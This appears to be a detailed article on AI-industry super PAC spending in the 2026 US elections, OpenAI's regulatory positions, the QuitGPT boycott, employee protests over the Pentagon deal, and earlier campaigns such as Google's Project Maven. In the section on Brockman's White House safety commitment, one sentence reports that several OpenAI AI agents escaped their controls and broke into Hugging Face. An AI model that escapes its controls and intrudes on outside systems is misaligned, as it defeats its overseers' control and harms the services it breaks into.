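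An organizer also called OpenAI's claim to support AI regulation "completely untrue". That is an exaggeration, because OpenAI has endorsed several binding state laws and asked Congress for mandatory rules. However, it adopted some of these positions late, and the group Brockman funded spent millions to defeat a co-author of one of those laws.

### How a super PAC works

MAGA Inc. and Leading the Future are super PACs, political committees that may raise unlimited sums from people and companies and spend them on elections, usually by buying their own advertisements. They may not give to candidates or coordinate spending with them. In the 2026 elections, by contrast, one person could give a candidate for Congress at most $3,500 for the primary and $3,500 for the general election, and companies could give candidates nothing. Super PACs grew out of court decisions in 2010, above all the Supreme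 Court's ruling in *Citizens United v. FEC* that the government may not limit corporations' independent spending on elections.

Super PACs must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but many work alongside nonprofits that can advertise on political issues without naming their donors. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept, Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke the disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not answer The Intercept's request for comment.

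### Brockman's gift to MAGA Inc.

The Brockmans gave MAGA Inc. $25 million in September 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026), the super PAC raised $102 million from July to December that year, so almost a quarter came from the couple. The operator of the exchange Crypto.com gave the next-largest sum, $20 million. The coalition was therefore right that the Brockmans' gift was the largest in the year-end report, which covers only those six months. No later gift from them to MAGA Inc. is known.

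Brockman's largest earlier political donation was $5,400 to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*. He told WIRED that he now gives to shape AI policy, not out of loyalty to a party. That may well be his motive, since the Trump administration sets much of that policy. But MAGA Inc. does not reserve his money for AI. It was raising funds to help Republicans keep control of Congress, so his donation helped the party whatever he intended.

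The Decoder suggested that large donors like Brockman may also hope for access to the administration. No public evidence connects the gift to OpenAI's military work. The Pentagon signed the prototype agreement three months before the gift and the classified-network agreement five months after it.

### Leading the Future and the missing $25 million

The Brockmans gave Leading the Future $25 million in 2025, and the group announced that they would give another $25 million in 2026. In February, the group told The New York Times that the money would arrive by the end of March. Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that the second donation never came.

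Brockman told OpenAI's staff on Slack in June that he had no plans to give more. "I feel terrible about the fact that LTF keeps reflecting on the company," he wrote, using the group's initials. The rally could not have caused this decision, which came months earlier, and the coalition could not have known about it because the Times published the message on 30 September, the day after the rally.

Pressure from OpenAI's employees probably contributed to Brockman's decision to stop giving. Some had criticized the donation as an attempt by company leaders to block regulation, and Brockman wrote that the group had become a distraction for people at OpenAI. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, drew the same conclusion from internal Slack messages. Brockman had also said in a May interview that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions. He did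 not publicly announce that he had stopped giving.

The $140 million figure comes from Leading the Future, which announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than that since their launch, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The group did not say that they still had it. The network said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, NOTUS reported, but the super PAC's federal filing for the same period shows $50.8 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The network's count included nonprofits, which may explain part of the gap. It may also have included pledges, such as the $25 million that the Brockmans never paid.

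At the end of June, the main committee had $31.5 million, after moving $20 million to its two affiliates. The network reported $34 million in its last filing before the election and had just over $20 million left afterward. Even so, few groups in American politics could match its funds.

### What OpenAI and Altman gave

OpenAI wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (1 June 2026) that it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, and that it had no political committee funded by its employees. It described the Brockmans' support for Leading the Future as personal, and wrote that it did not direct the group or have any view into its operations.

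Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had given staff the same message in February. According to Gold in *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs*, he told CNN that the company wanted to keep control of its political spending. That is a sensible reason. As Brockman's experience showed, the public may hold a donor responsible for the races a super PAC enters, even though he can't choose them.

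| Who gave | To whom | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman | MAGA Inc. | $25 million |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million, with another $25 million announced but not paid |
| OpenAI | Super PACs, candidates or campaigns | Nothing as of June 2026, by its own account |
| Sam Altman | Trump's inaugural committee | $1 million |

Altman's gift was also personal, and it paid for festivities, not an election campaign. Press reports on the filings of MAGA Inc. and Leading the Future do not list him among the super PACs' main donors. The coalition was therefore justified in criticizing Brockman's donations, but a claim that OpenAI or Altman had funded either one would need other evidence.

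### How Leading the Future chose its races

Leading the Future launched in August 2025, a month after the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Fortune (2025) reported that the group would spend $100 million to support AI-friendly politicians in both parties. Its main aim is a single national AI law that overrides state ones, which lawyers call preemption. The industry argues that 50 sets of rules would slow development and help China (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). A newer group, Innovation Council Action, has the same aim.

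Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. Fairshake raised a very large sum, spent some of it punishing candidates who wanted to regulate the industry, and spent the rest on friendly candidates in both parties. Leading the Future has one affiliate for each party, American Mission for Republicans and Think Big for Democrats.

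Candidates' views on preemption are a good guide to whom the super PAC supports. Andy Barr, a Republican running for the Senate in Kentucky, wanted Congress to stop states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Amanda McKinney in Washington State both opposed heavy regulation on their campaign websites. These examples come from a Reuters report of 21 October, relayed by the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網 in *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*. Reuters counted at least 48 congressional races the group was trying to influence.

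Much of the money went to primaries. In a district that one party always wins, the primary effectively decides who goes to Congress. Few people vote in it, and the winner may hold the seat for decades, so a few hundred thousand dollars can buy more influence there than in a close general election.

One example is Chris Gober, who ran in March for the Republican nomination to an open House seat in Texas. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission spent about $372,000 on a television advertisement that called him a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". The ad did not mention AI. The closest it came was a line about investing in technology in Texas to "defeat China". Gober won the nomination.

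Republican voters who saw the ad would have learned that Gober supported Trump, which was probably true of his rivals as well. The law required the ad to name its sponsor, but voters would not have known from the name "American Mission" that AI investors had paid for it. The group could promote lighter AI regulation by helping a candidate who agreed with it and might remember the help, without having to persuade voters.

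### The groups that support regulation

Leading the Future's main opponent is Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards and also has an affiliate for each party. Its best-known supporter, Anthropic, gave $20 million in February to Public First Action, a related nonprofit, and had given at least $40 million by October. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave Public First another $1 million himself, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

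Anthropic stipulated that its money must not go toward elections, but money for policy education can free other donations for campaigns. The nonprofit does not publish a list of its donors, so outsiders cannot trace the effect.

In July, some OpenAI employees said they would pool more than $200,000 to oppose the group that Brockman, the company's president, had funded. The money would go to the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports regulation. Their pledge was less than one percent of Brockman's contribution, but it is good evidence that he did not speak for everyone at the company.

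On the day of the rally, the Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that works on election law, published *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The study found that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and undisclosed-donor groups tied to the industry. The donors it named included Brockman, Altman, the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI and Anthropic.

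The total includes money for stricter regulation as well as against it. If all of Anthropic's $40 million or more is counted, over a fifth of the total went to a group that wants stricter rules. The study also lists OpenAI as a donor, which conflicts with the company's statement in June. OpenAI may have changed its practice over the summer, or the study may have grouped the company with its executives.

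The study argues that a tiny number of rich donors drown out everyone else when Congress decides how to regulate their industry, a criticism that applies to both sides. It recommends better disclosure, stricter enforcement of the rule against coordinating with candidates, and eventually an end to unlimited spending. A voter who favors AI regulation might still welcome Public First's spending, believing that nobody else could afford to counter Leading the Future.

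### The campaign against Alex Bores

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York State legislator running for a House seat in Manhattan. He had co-authored the RAISE Act, a state law that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary. Public First spent about $15 million to support him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Using federal records, The Intercept counted slightly less, $21.3 million for both networks together.

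Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future's target lost, but not to an opponent of regulation. The group did not celebrate the result, and one of its critics suggested that it knew it had not caused the loss, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Bores told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

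The result is also poor evidence that pro-regulation money can protect a legislator, since his supporters outspent his opponents by nearly two to one and he still lost. But even if the ads changed few votes, the race could deter other legislators, because anyone thinking of sponsoring a state AI bill now knows it may bring $8 million in attacks.

The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. He went on to attack the AI industry's political money in his campaign for the state Senate, and won.

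### How AI money did in November

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The two main networks spent $50.7 million of it in the primaries. Sledge found that by late October, only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Observers told him the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, said the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

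Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. This was the most the industry spent on any competitive general-election race. Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." In Fortune's tally of the closest races, most Republicans supported by either AI network lost. Voters also rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

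These losses do not show that AI money harmed the candidates who received it. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress. Many Republicans would have lost even without the AI money, which evidently was not enough to prevent their defeat.

A super PAC's share of winners is no better a measure, because the PAC can raise it by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. Fairshake claimed a success rate of roughly 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates had won all 74 races in which they were favored but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, also mostly on safe seats. That spending may have earned the gratitude of the members of Congress who won those seats, but it did not decide their races.

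Altman had already reached an unfavorable verdict. He said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Whether OpenAI supports regulation

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published three weeks before the rally, Lehane (2026) asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules. The rules would cover the few companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, and require common testing, independent assessment and incident reports. Until Congress acts, he wrote, states should keep passing their own laws. He listed three that OpenAI had supported: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

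He also endorsed four California bills that were waiting for Governor Gavin Newsom's signature:

- SB 813, on approving independent organizations to assess AI risks;
- AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors;
- SB 1119, on protecting children who use companion chatbots;
- AB 1864, on screening orders for synthetic genes, which someone could use to make a biological weapon.

This is real support for regulation, since several of these measures would impose duties on OpenAI that it could not drop at will. But OpenAI endorsed the four bills only after the legislature had passed them, too late to do much to win votes. The endorsements could still have influenced Newsom, who in 2024 vetoed an AI safety bill that OpenAI had opposed. Lehane acknowledged that the company had earlier declined to endorse some of the four bills and attributed the change to a recent jump in what AI models can do.

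The organizer's charge is more persuasive when applied to Brockman. The group he funded has worked against some of what OpenAI says it wants.

| Issue | OpenAI's stated position | What Leading the Future did |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | Supports it | Spent over $8.1 million against its co-author |
| State AI laws | States should act until Congress does | Supported candidates such as Barr, who would block them |
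| National rules | Mandatory safety requirements for the most capable models | Called for a national framework but opposed rules that unduly restrict or delay AI |

Leading the Future and OpenAI both want a national AI law, but what it requires matters a great deal. Congress could override every state AI law and require companies only to publish a safety policy of their choosing. That would give Leading the Future the single national rulebook it wants. It would also free OpenAI from the RAISE Act's duty to report serious incidents, but it would fall well short of what Lehane requested.

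Leading the Future's spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, told Reuters that the group supports politicians who would work for a strong and responsible national framework. Brockman wrote in 2025 that being pro-AI does not mean being against regulation. Charlie Blaettler of the Guardrails Alliance was unconvinced, arguing that some industry leaders may express support for safety rules because the public likes them, while paying super PACs to elect opponents of those rules. His criticism fits the evidence better than "completely untrue" does, because it acknowledges OpenAI's endorsements.

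Brockman did donate his own money, as OpenAI replied, but the claim that he acted as a private person became less convincing on 30 September, when he and five other technology executives signed a voluntary safety commitment at the White House. Brockman signed on OpenAI's behalf. The executives promised to work with independent auditors and to keep their AI tools from accessing computer systems in unintended ways. OpenAI had recently disclosed that several of its AI agents had escaped their controls and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Brockman was therefore promising the government safer AI while his earlier donation helped fund a campaign against stricter rules. The commitment is also weaker than the laws Lehane endorsed, because a company can abandon a voluntary promise.

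None of the measures in Lehane's post would restrict sales to the military or ICE, so even if he was sincere, they would not meet the coalition's demands on contracts.

Two days before the election, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's post-election power play* that OpenAI was preparing a lobbying drive for the new political climate in Washington. The company planned to propose "speed limits" for AI, by which Lehane meant mandatory safeguards to keep people in control of the most powerful systems. It also planned to offer formal commitments to communities near its data centers and to propose state laws giving residents a say in how companies build them. It wanted people to call the data centers "AI compute campuses", though the new name would not lower neighbors' electricity bills. Lehane attributed the company's urgency to rapid advances in AI, but the expected Democratic victory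 was clearly another reason, since OpenAI timed the campaign to start right after the vote.

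## The QuitGPT boycott and other protests at OpenAI

Brockman's gift to MAGA Inc. also prompted QuitGPT, which asks people to stop using and paying for ChatGPT. The coalition asked the public to join this boycott. QuitGPT's organizers count more than four million supporters but estimate that the campaign directly caused only about 200,000 canceled subscriptions. Americans deleted the app in unusual numbers after the Pentagon deal of February 2026, yet ChatGPT's total audience kept growing. Public and employee anger very probably led OpenAI to amend the deal within three days. The street protest of 3 March came too late to contribute to that decision.

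### Who started QuitGPT and what it asks

In February, QuitGPT described its organizers on its website as democracy activists worried that AI companies were contributing to authoritarianism in the United States. Some of the organizers are anonymous. In the interview *Raving Against the Machine*, they told the nonprofit Psst.org that they began by complaining to friends about Brockman's donation, then posted about it on Instagram. Their first post got 20 million views.

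Participants can stop using ChatGPT altogether, cancel a paid subscription, or spread the word. The website suggested switching to small services that put privacy first, such as Confer and Lumo, or to the big rivals Gemini and Claude. It advised against Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company.

The donation topped the site's long list of complaints, which also included ICE's résumé tool, users who lost touch with reality after long conversations with chatbots, planned advertisements in ChatGPT, and the environmental harm from data centers. The site called OpenAI the top spender behind the super PAC Leading the Future, though the Brockmans gave that money personally.

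The organizers chose OpenAI partly because they thought it was vulnerable. They argued that ChatGPT was losing market share, that its users were young and progressive, and that OpenAI was losing three times what it earned. They said punishing one company would make other chief executives "think twice before they get in bed with Trump". The historian Rutger Bregman made a similar case in the Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*, noting that OpenAI was on track to lose $14 billion that year. The organizers also quote his view that boycotts work best when they are narrow and easy.

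OpenAI's losses are weaker evidence that a boycott would hurt the company than they may seem. Free users consume computing power and bring in little or no money, so the losses shrink slightly when one leaves. Losing a subscriber does reduce revenue. Free users still matter because they may subscribe later or see advertisements, and because investors value a large audience.

QuitGPT's conditions for ending the boycott differ from the coalition's demands. In February it wanted OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump, Republicans and the super PAC. By the time of the Psst.org interview, it also wanted OpenAI to refuse to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. Neither version requires OpenAI to stop working with the Pentagon, refuse ICE as a customer or sign the Democracy Pledge. QuitGPT could therefore end its boycott even if OpenAI met none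 of the coalition's three demands.

The alternatives the campaign suggests also address its complaint about donations better than the coalition's complaint about the military. Someone who leaves ChatGPT for Gemini switches to a product from Google, which has its own agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks.

Brockman's decision to stop funding Leading the Future comes closest to meeting one of QuitGPT's conditions, though he never made the public commitment the campaign wanted. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, linked the decision to "intense backlash". The boycott was part of that backlash, but pressure from OpenAI employees probably mattered more.

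### Supporters, pledges and cancellations

QuitGPT's supporter count grew quickly, partly because it covered much more than cancellations. The earliest figure, reported in TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, was more than 17,000 signed pledges, including those of people who only intended to cancel. Later in February, Futurism reported 700,000 supporters. According to a footnote on QuitGPT's website, the campaign's count included anyone who had joined on the site or shared the campaign on social media.

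| When in 2026 | Supporters claimed | What the figure covered |
|---|---|---|
| February | 17,000 | Pledges by people who had canceled or would cancel |
| Mid-February | 700,000 | Sign-ups on the website and shares on social media |
| Early March | 2.5 million | Cancellations, pledges and shares |
| June | 4 million | Signatures, shares and app usage data |

The March figure comes from FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) and the June figure from Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*. The campaign did not explain how it converted app usage data into a number of supporters, or how it avoided counting people twice. A student who signed the petition, shared two posts and deleted the app might appear in the total four times, and the total would also include a student who shared one post but kept using ChatGPT every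 day.

In an interview with Psst.org, the organizers claim four and a half million supporters but only 200,000 cancellations. Psst.org did not verify either figure. Its introduction to the interview credits the campaign with mobilizing over four million people "to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions", which could be mistaken for the number of cancellations.

If all 200,000 had paid $20 a month, the price of the standard Plus plan, OpenAI would have lost $48 million a year. At the end of February, the company's annualized revenue, its monthly revenue multiplied by twelve, was $25 billion, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*. The loss would have been about 0.2 percent of that.

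The organizers also said the cancellations had cut OpenAI's "market cap" by $1.5 billion. OpenAI was not publicly traded, so it had no market price to measure this. They probably multiplied the lost revenue by about thirty, roughly the ratio of OpenAI's valuation to its revenue at the time. That assumes investors would lower the valuation in proportion to lost revenue, and the valuation has since risen sharply.

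The campaign could reduce OpenAI's revenue faster by targeting institutional customers. The organizers said one supporter had gathered 500 signatures asking the University of Edinburgh to cancel a contract worth over a million dollars a year. Losing that contract would cost OpenAI as much as losing more than 4,000 Plus subscribers.

### The 295 percent rise in uninstalls

The best-known evidence for the boycott's effect comes from Sensor Tower, which estimates app usage. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 percent on Saturday, 28 February, compared with the day before. From that Saturday to the following Tuesday, daily uninstalls averaged three times their level over the previous 30 days.

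QuitGPT's organizers said the increase was almost 600 percent, about double Sensor Tower's figure for the Saturday. They did not say where their number came from.

Sensor Tower published the percentages but not the number of people they represent. If 50 million Americans had the app and 20,000 deleted it on a normal day, a 295 percent rise would mean 79,000 deletions, or 59,000 more than usual. At three times the normal rate over the four days, 160,000 extra people would delete it, about 0.3 percent of the 50 million.

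If 200,000 people normally deleted the app each day, the same percentages would mean 1.6 million extra deletions, or about 3 percent of users. The headline figure is consistent with either case. Deleting the app also does not cancel a subscription, and the user can still open ChatGPT in a web browser or reinstall the app.

Sensor Tower's estimates of active users are more informative. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell 13 percent on the Saturday and another 5 percent on the Sunday, but people use chatbots less on weekends. Compared with the previous week, daily users were down only 2 percent. Sensor Tower put Sunday's website visits 17 percent below those of 23 February, but that was a Monday, so some of the drop may also be a weekend effect. Worldwide, ChatGPT's daily users rose 3 percent on Monday, 2 March.

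Claude gained from the dispute. It became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store that Saturday, and on the Monday it passed ChatGPT in daily US downloads for the first time. Its daily users worldwide rose 10 percent that day. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large, so it would have lost less than 0.2 percent of that audience even if all the extra Claude users had abandoned it. Claude had also been climbing the store's rankings before the deal, from 124th place a month earlier, and importing history from another chatbot had recently become easier.

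The Pentagon deal almost certainly caused the jump in uninstalls. Nothing else in the news that weekend explains it as well, and one-star reviews of ChatGPT rose 775 percent on the same day. How much QuitGPT contributed is harder to establish. It had been calling for a boycott for weeks without a comparable jump, but it gave angry users something to join and publicized the deal to a large following.

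### Users and revenue later in 2026

ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in early March. In June it became the fastest app to reach one billion monthly users, according to a Sensor Tower estimate reported in TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). The two figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because the first is for weekly users of ChatGPT and the second is for monthly users of the app, but they rule out a mass exodus. If all four and a half million supporters had quit for good, ChatGPT would have lost about half of one percent of its weekly users.

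OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $21.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $25 billion in late February. That period includes QuitGPT's first month but ends before most of the reaction to the Pentagon deal. At the time of DevDay, OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion. Investors would be unlikely to consider that price if they thought customers were leaving in large numbers, but the valuation also reflects business sales and expectations about future models, which a consumer boycott barely affects.

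The boycott may still have slowed ChatGPT's growth slightly, since a loss of a few hundred thousand subscribers would not be visible in totals this large. A fall in ChatGPT's market share would not be good evidence that the boycott worked, because the organizers said ChatGPT was already losing share when they started. The evidence supports a short burst of deletions after the deal and a lasting loss too small to measure from public figures.

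### The employees' letters

OpenAI employees were pressing the company before it signed the deal. In an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", workers at Google and OpenAI asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing what the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic. They objected to the use of their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. They did not ask their companies to stop working with the military, a demand the coalition later made.

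By the afternoon of Thursday, 26 February, more than 160 people at Google and more than 40 at OpenAI had signed the open letter, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The organizers verified signatures but let signers stay anonymous to the public. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later reported over 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported nearly a thousand.

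Most of the signers worked at Google, but Google's parent company employed nearly 200,000 people, while OpenAI employed fewer than 10,000. At the time of Engadget's count, about one in 500 employees of Google's parent had signed, compared with at least one in 200 at OpenAI. Both shares are small, but an AI company can find it harder to replace a few dozen researchers than a few thousand subscribers.

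On 9 March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. They signed in a personal capacity and argued that punishing Anthropic would damage American competitiveness in AI. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) also reported that Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, had resigned over the Pentagon deal. She said surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got".

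### Did pressure change the deal?

OpenAI added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans and said the NSA would not use its services. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked ‘Sloppy’* (2026) reported the additions at about 7 p.m. San Francisco time on Monday, 2 March. QuitGPT's protest was due to begin roughly 21 hours later, so it could not have caused them, though OpenAI may have known it was coming.

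Other pressure came early enough to influence OpenAI's decision to reopen the contract. Over the weekend, users deleted the app, lawyers and journalists criticized the contract wording, and protesters covered the sidewalk outside OpenAI's offices with chalk, as Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal amid backlash* (2026) described. OpenAI reopened the contract three days after announcing it, and the reason Altman gave on Monday, that the deal had looked sloppy, concerned how other people saw it. The company was therefore very probably responding to criticism.

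It is harder to say whose criticism mattered. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought the employees' criticism did. In a leaked memo, he wrote that OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms because its leaders "cared about placating employees", while Anthropic cared about preventing abuse. He was an angry competitor, and he later apologized for the memo's tone and called its assessment out of date.

OpenAI was planning the safeguards in the original deal before the public backlash. By Friday, 27 February, it already planned to keep its models in the cloud and have researchers with security clearances track their use, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). The employees' letter was already circulating, but OpenAI may have settled on these safeguards without it.

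The pressure also had limits. The letter gave autonomous weapons the same weight as surveillance, but OpenAI obtained new wording only on surveillance. The Pentagon could easily accept that change because it said it had never wanted to spy on Americans. It had no such reason to give way on weapons that its own policy permits. Platformer reported later that week that OpenAI was seeking more safeguards, but the company has published no further change to the terms. Many of the protesters wanted OpenAI to withdraw from the deal, but it did not.

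### The protest of 3 March

QuitGPT held its protest outside OpenAI's headquarters from 4 to 6 p.m. on Tuesday, 3 March. Strong winds blew some signs away, and security guards kept people off the company's property. Demonstrators wrote "No killer robots" and "Quit your job!" on the sidewalk in chalk. One organizer wore a cardboard robot mask, as protesters at DevDay would in September.

Estimates of the crowd range from about three dozen to a hundred. Platformer gave the lowest, and Business Insider's *I was at a QuitGPT protest* counted 40 to 50. Landymore, in *The Rage at OpenAI Has Grown So Immense*, wrote "some fifty", but he quotes Business Insider's interviews and may have relied on its count. The photographer Thomas Hunter wrote "around one hundred" in his caption to *SF OpenAI Pentagon Protest 01* (2026). People come and go during a two-hour protest, so a single head count will be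 lower than an estimate of total attendance. A crowd of 40 to 60 at any one time, with more passing through, would fit all of these accounts.

The amendment had not satisfied everyone. San Francisco resident Niki Dupuis told Local News Matters that nothing she had seen of the deal convinced her that OpenAI's limits were as strict as Anthropic's. In a statement defending the deal, OpenAI had argued that the military "absolutely needs strong AI models" and that a good future would require deep collaboration between government and AI labs.

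Many people had come for other reasons. Platformer's reporter met a climate worker concerned about data centers, a retired teacher who hated billionaires, and a software engineer who mainly objected to the government's treatment of Anthropic. David Krueger, a computer science professor who wanted a "broad anti-AI coalition", warned the crowd that AI "will kill everybody". Yet most of the protesters the reporter spoke to used AI regularly, and several were loyal to Claude. QuitGPT's organizers told Psst.org that they are "not an anti-AI movement".

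### Other San Francisco protests and their demands

Several more protests followed in the city that year. The table includes the CloseAI rally for comparison. Activists also called protests for 21 March and 14 November.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Organizer | Size | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | OpenAI | QuitGPT | About 36 to 100 | Quit ChatGPT over the Pentagon deal |
| 11 July | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Stop the AI Race | Hundreds | Each lab's chief executive commits to a pause if the other labs pause too |
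| 17 September | Dreamforce | Stop the AI Race | About two dozen | End the race to build more powerful AI |
| 29 September | DevDay | Coalition led by Bay Resistance | About 100, by its own count | End military and ICE contracts; sign the Democracy Pledge |
| 20 October | OpenAI | Irreplaceable | About two dozen | Freeze AI development so that the public and Congress can set rules |

The July march was the largest of the five protests, but it was also the only one on a weekend, so crowd size is a poor measure of which demand had the most support. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, estimated that the July crowd was in the low hundreds. He wrote that he would not have joined a march against AI in general, and came because the demand was clear and companies could conceivably meet it.

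Stop the AI Race asks each major lab's chief executive to promise publicly to pause work on the most powerful models if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same. OpenAI could make that promise without stopping any work, because the pause would begin only when its rivals agreed. Anthropic's research institute has come close, writing that it expected the company to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so and outsiders could verify it. The difficulty is getting Chinese and American companies to agree and then checking that none of them is secretly training a model.

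OpenAI could meet the CloseAI coalition's demands without waiting for other companies or slowing its own development, but this would not give Stop the AI Race anything it wants. If OpenAI paused all training of new models but kept selling its existing ones to the Pentagon, Stop the AI Race would be pleased, while the coalition would still have reason to protest.

The two kinds of protest also treat OpenAI's competitors differently. In March, the graffiti outside Anthropic's offices mostly praised the company for refusing the Pentagon, and QuitGPT recommends Claude as an alternative to ChatGPT. In July, marchers protested against Anthropic at its headquarters. Anthropic's refusal to supply autonomous weapons does not address the main objection of people who fear that any company may build an AI it cannot control.

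Boycotts differ in the same way. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) called on the public to boycott the whole technology, which would include Claude and Gemini, because its developers had no serious plan for managing its dangers. For people worried about AI itself, this is more consistent than switching from one chatbot to another, but it requires much more of each participant and is probably harder to sustain.

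The groups have nevertheless worked together. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and labor unions founded Irreplaceable, which organized the October protest as part of a walkout in 50 cities and college campuses. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported that an organizer from Stop the AI Race spoke at Irreplaceable's San Francisco rally. The partners listed on Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* also include Schools Drop ICE, the climate group Sunrise Movement and the union National Nurses United.

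A freeze suits such an alliance because it would help members with different goals. It would give more time to people worried about losing control of AI, and it could slow the building of data centers that climate groups oppose. But it would not stop ICE or the Pentagon from using existing models, so the immigrant-rights and antiwar groups would still need the coalition's demands on contracts.

Some activists have gone further than holding rallies. On 10 August, police arrested 13 students who had occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026).

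## Earlier campaigns against technology companies' contracts

By the time of the CloseAI rally, campaigners had spent eight years trying to stop technology companies from working for the military and immigration authorities. Google let a Pentagon contract lapse after protests in 2018, the software company Chef gave up its ICE contract in 2019, and Microsoft cut some services to an Israeli intelligence unit in 2025. GitHub faced similar pressure to Chef but kept selling to ICE. The companies that gave in lost little money, and the government customers mostly found the same service elsewhere. Google has since returned to military AI, on terms that legal experts consider looser than OpenAI's.

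### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google supplied AI that labeled buildings, vehicles and other objects in the footage, which helped analysts find targets for air strikes on the Islamic State. Google won the work that September as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a Virginia company. The Intercept (2018) described this arrangement as an attempt to conceal Google's role.

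Google's executives told employees that the contract was worth only $9 million, but privately they expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. Even that would have been about 0.2% of the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, but it would have given Google a way into a market that Amazon and Microsoft dominated.

The press revealed Google's contract for Maven, a Pentagon AI drone project, in March 2018. By April about 4,000 employees had signed a letter saying that "Google should not be in the business of war" (Castelino, 2018, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*). The Jerusalem Post's *Google plans not to renew military deal protested by employees* reported that by June more than 6,400 had signed and at least 13 had resigned. Alphabet then had about 85,000 employees, so roughly one in 13 had signed. On 1 June Diane Greene, Google's cloud chief, told her staff that "there will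 be no follow-on to Maven" (ITPro Today, *Google Won't Renew Pentagon AI Drone Deal After Staff Backlash*).

Google kept working on Maven until the contract ended in March 2019, and it never promised to leave the defense business. But it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. Shortly before the contract ended, a Google executive told employees in an email obtained by The Intercept (2019) that another company would take over the work and run part of it on Google's ordinary cloud service.

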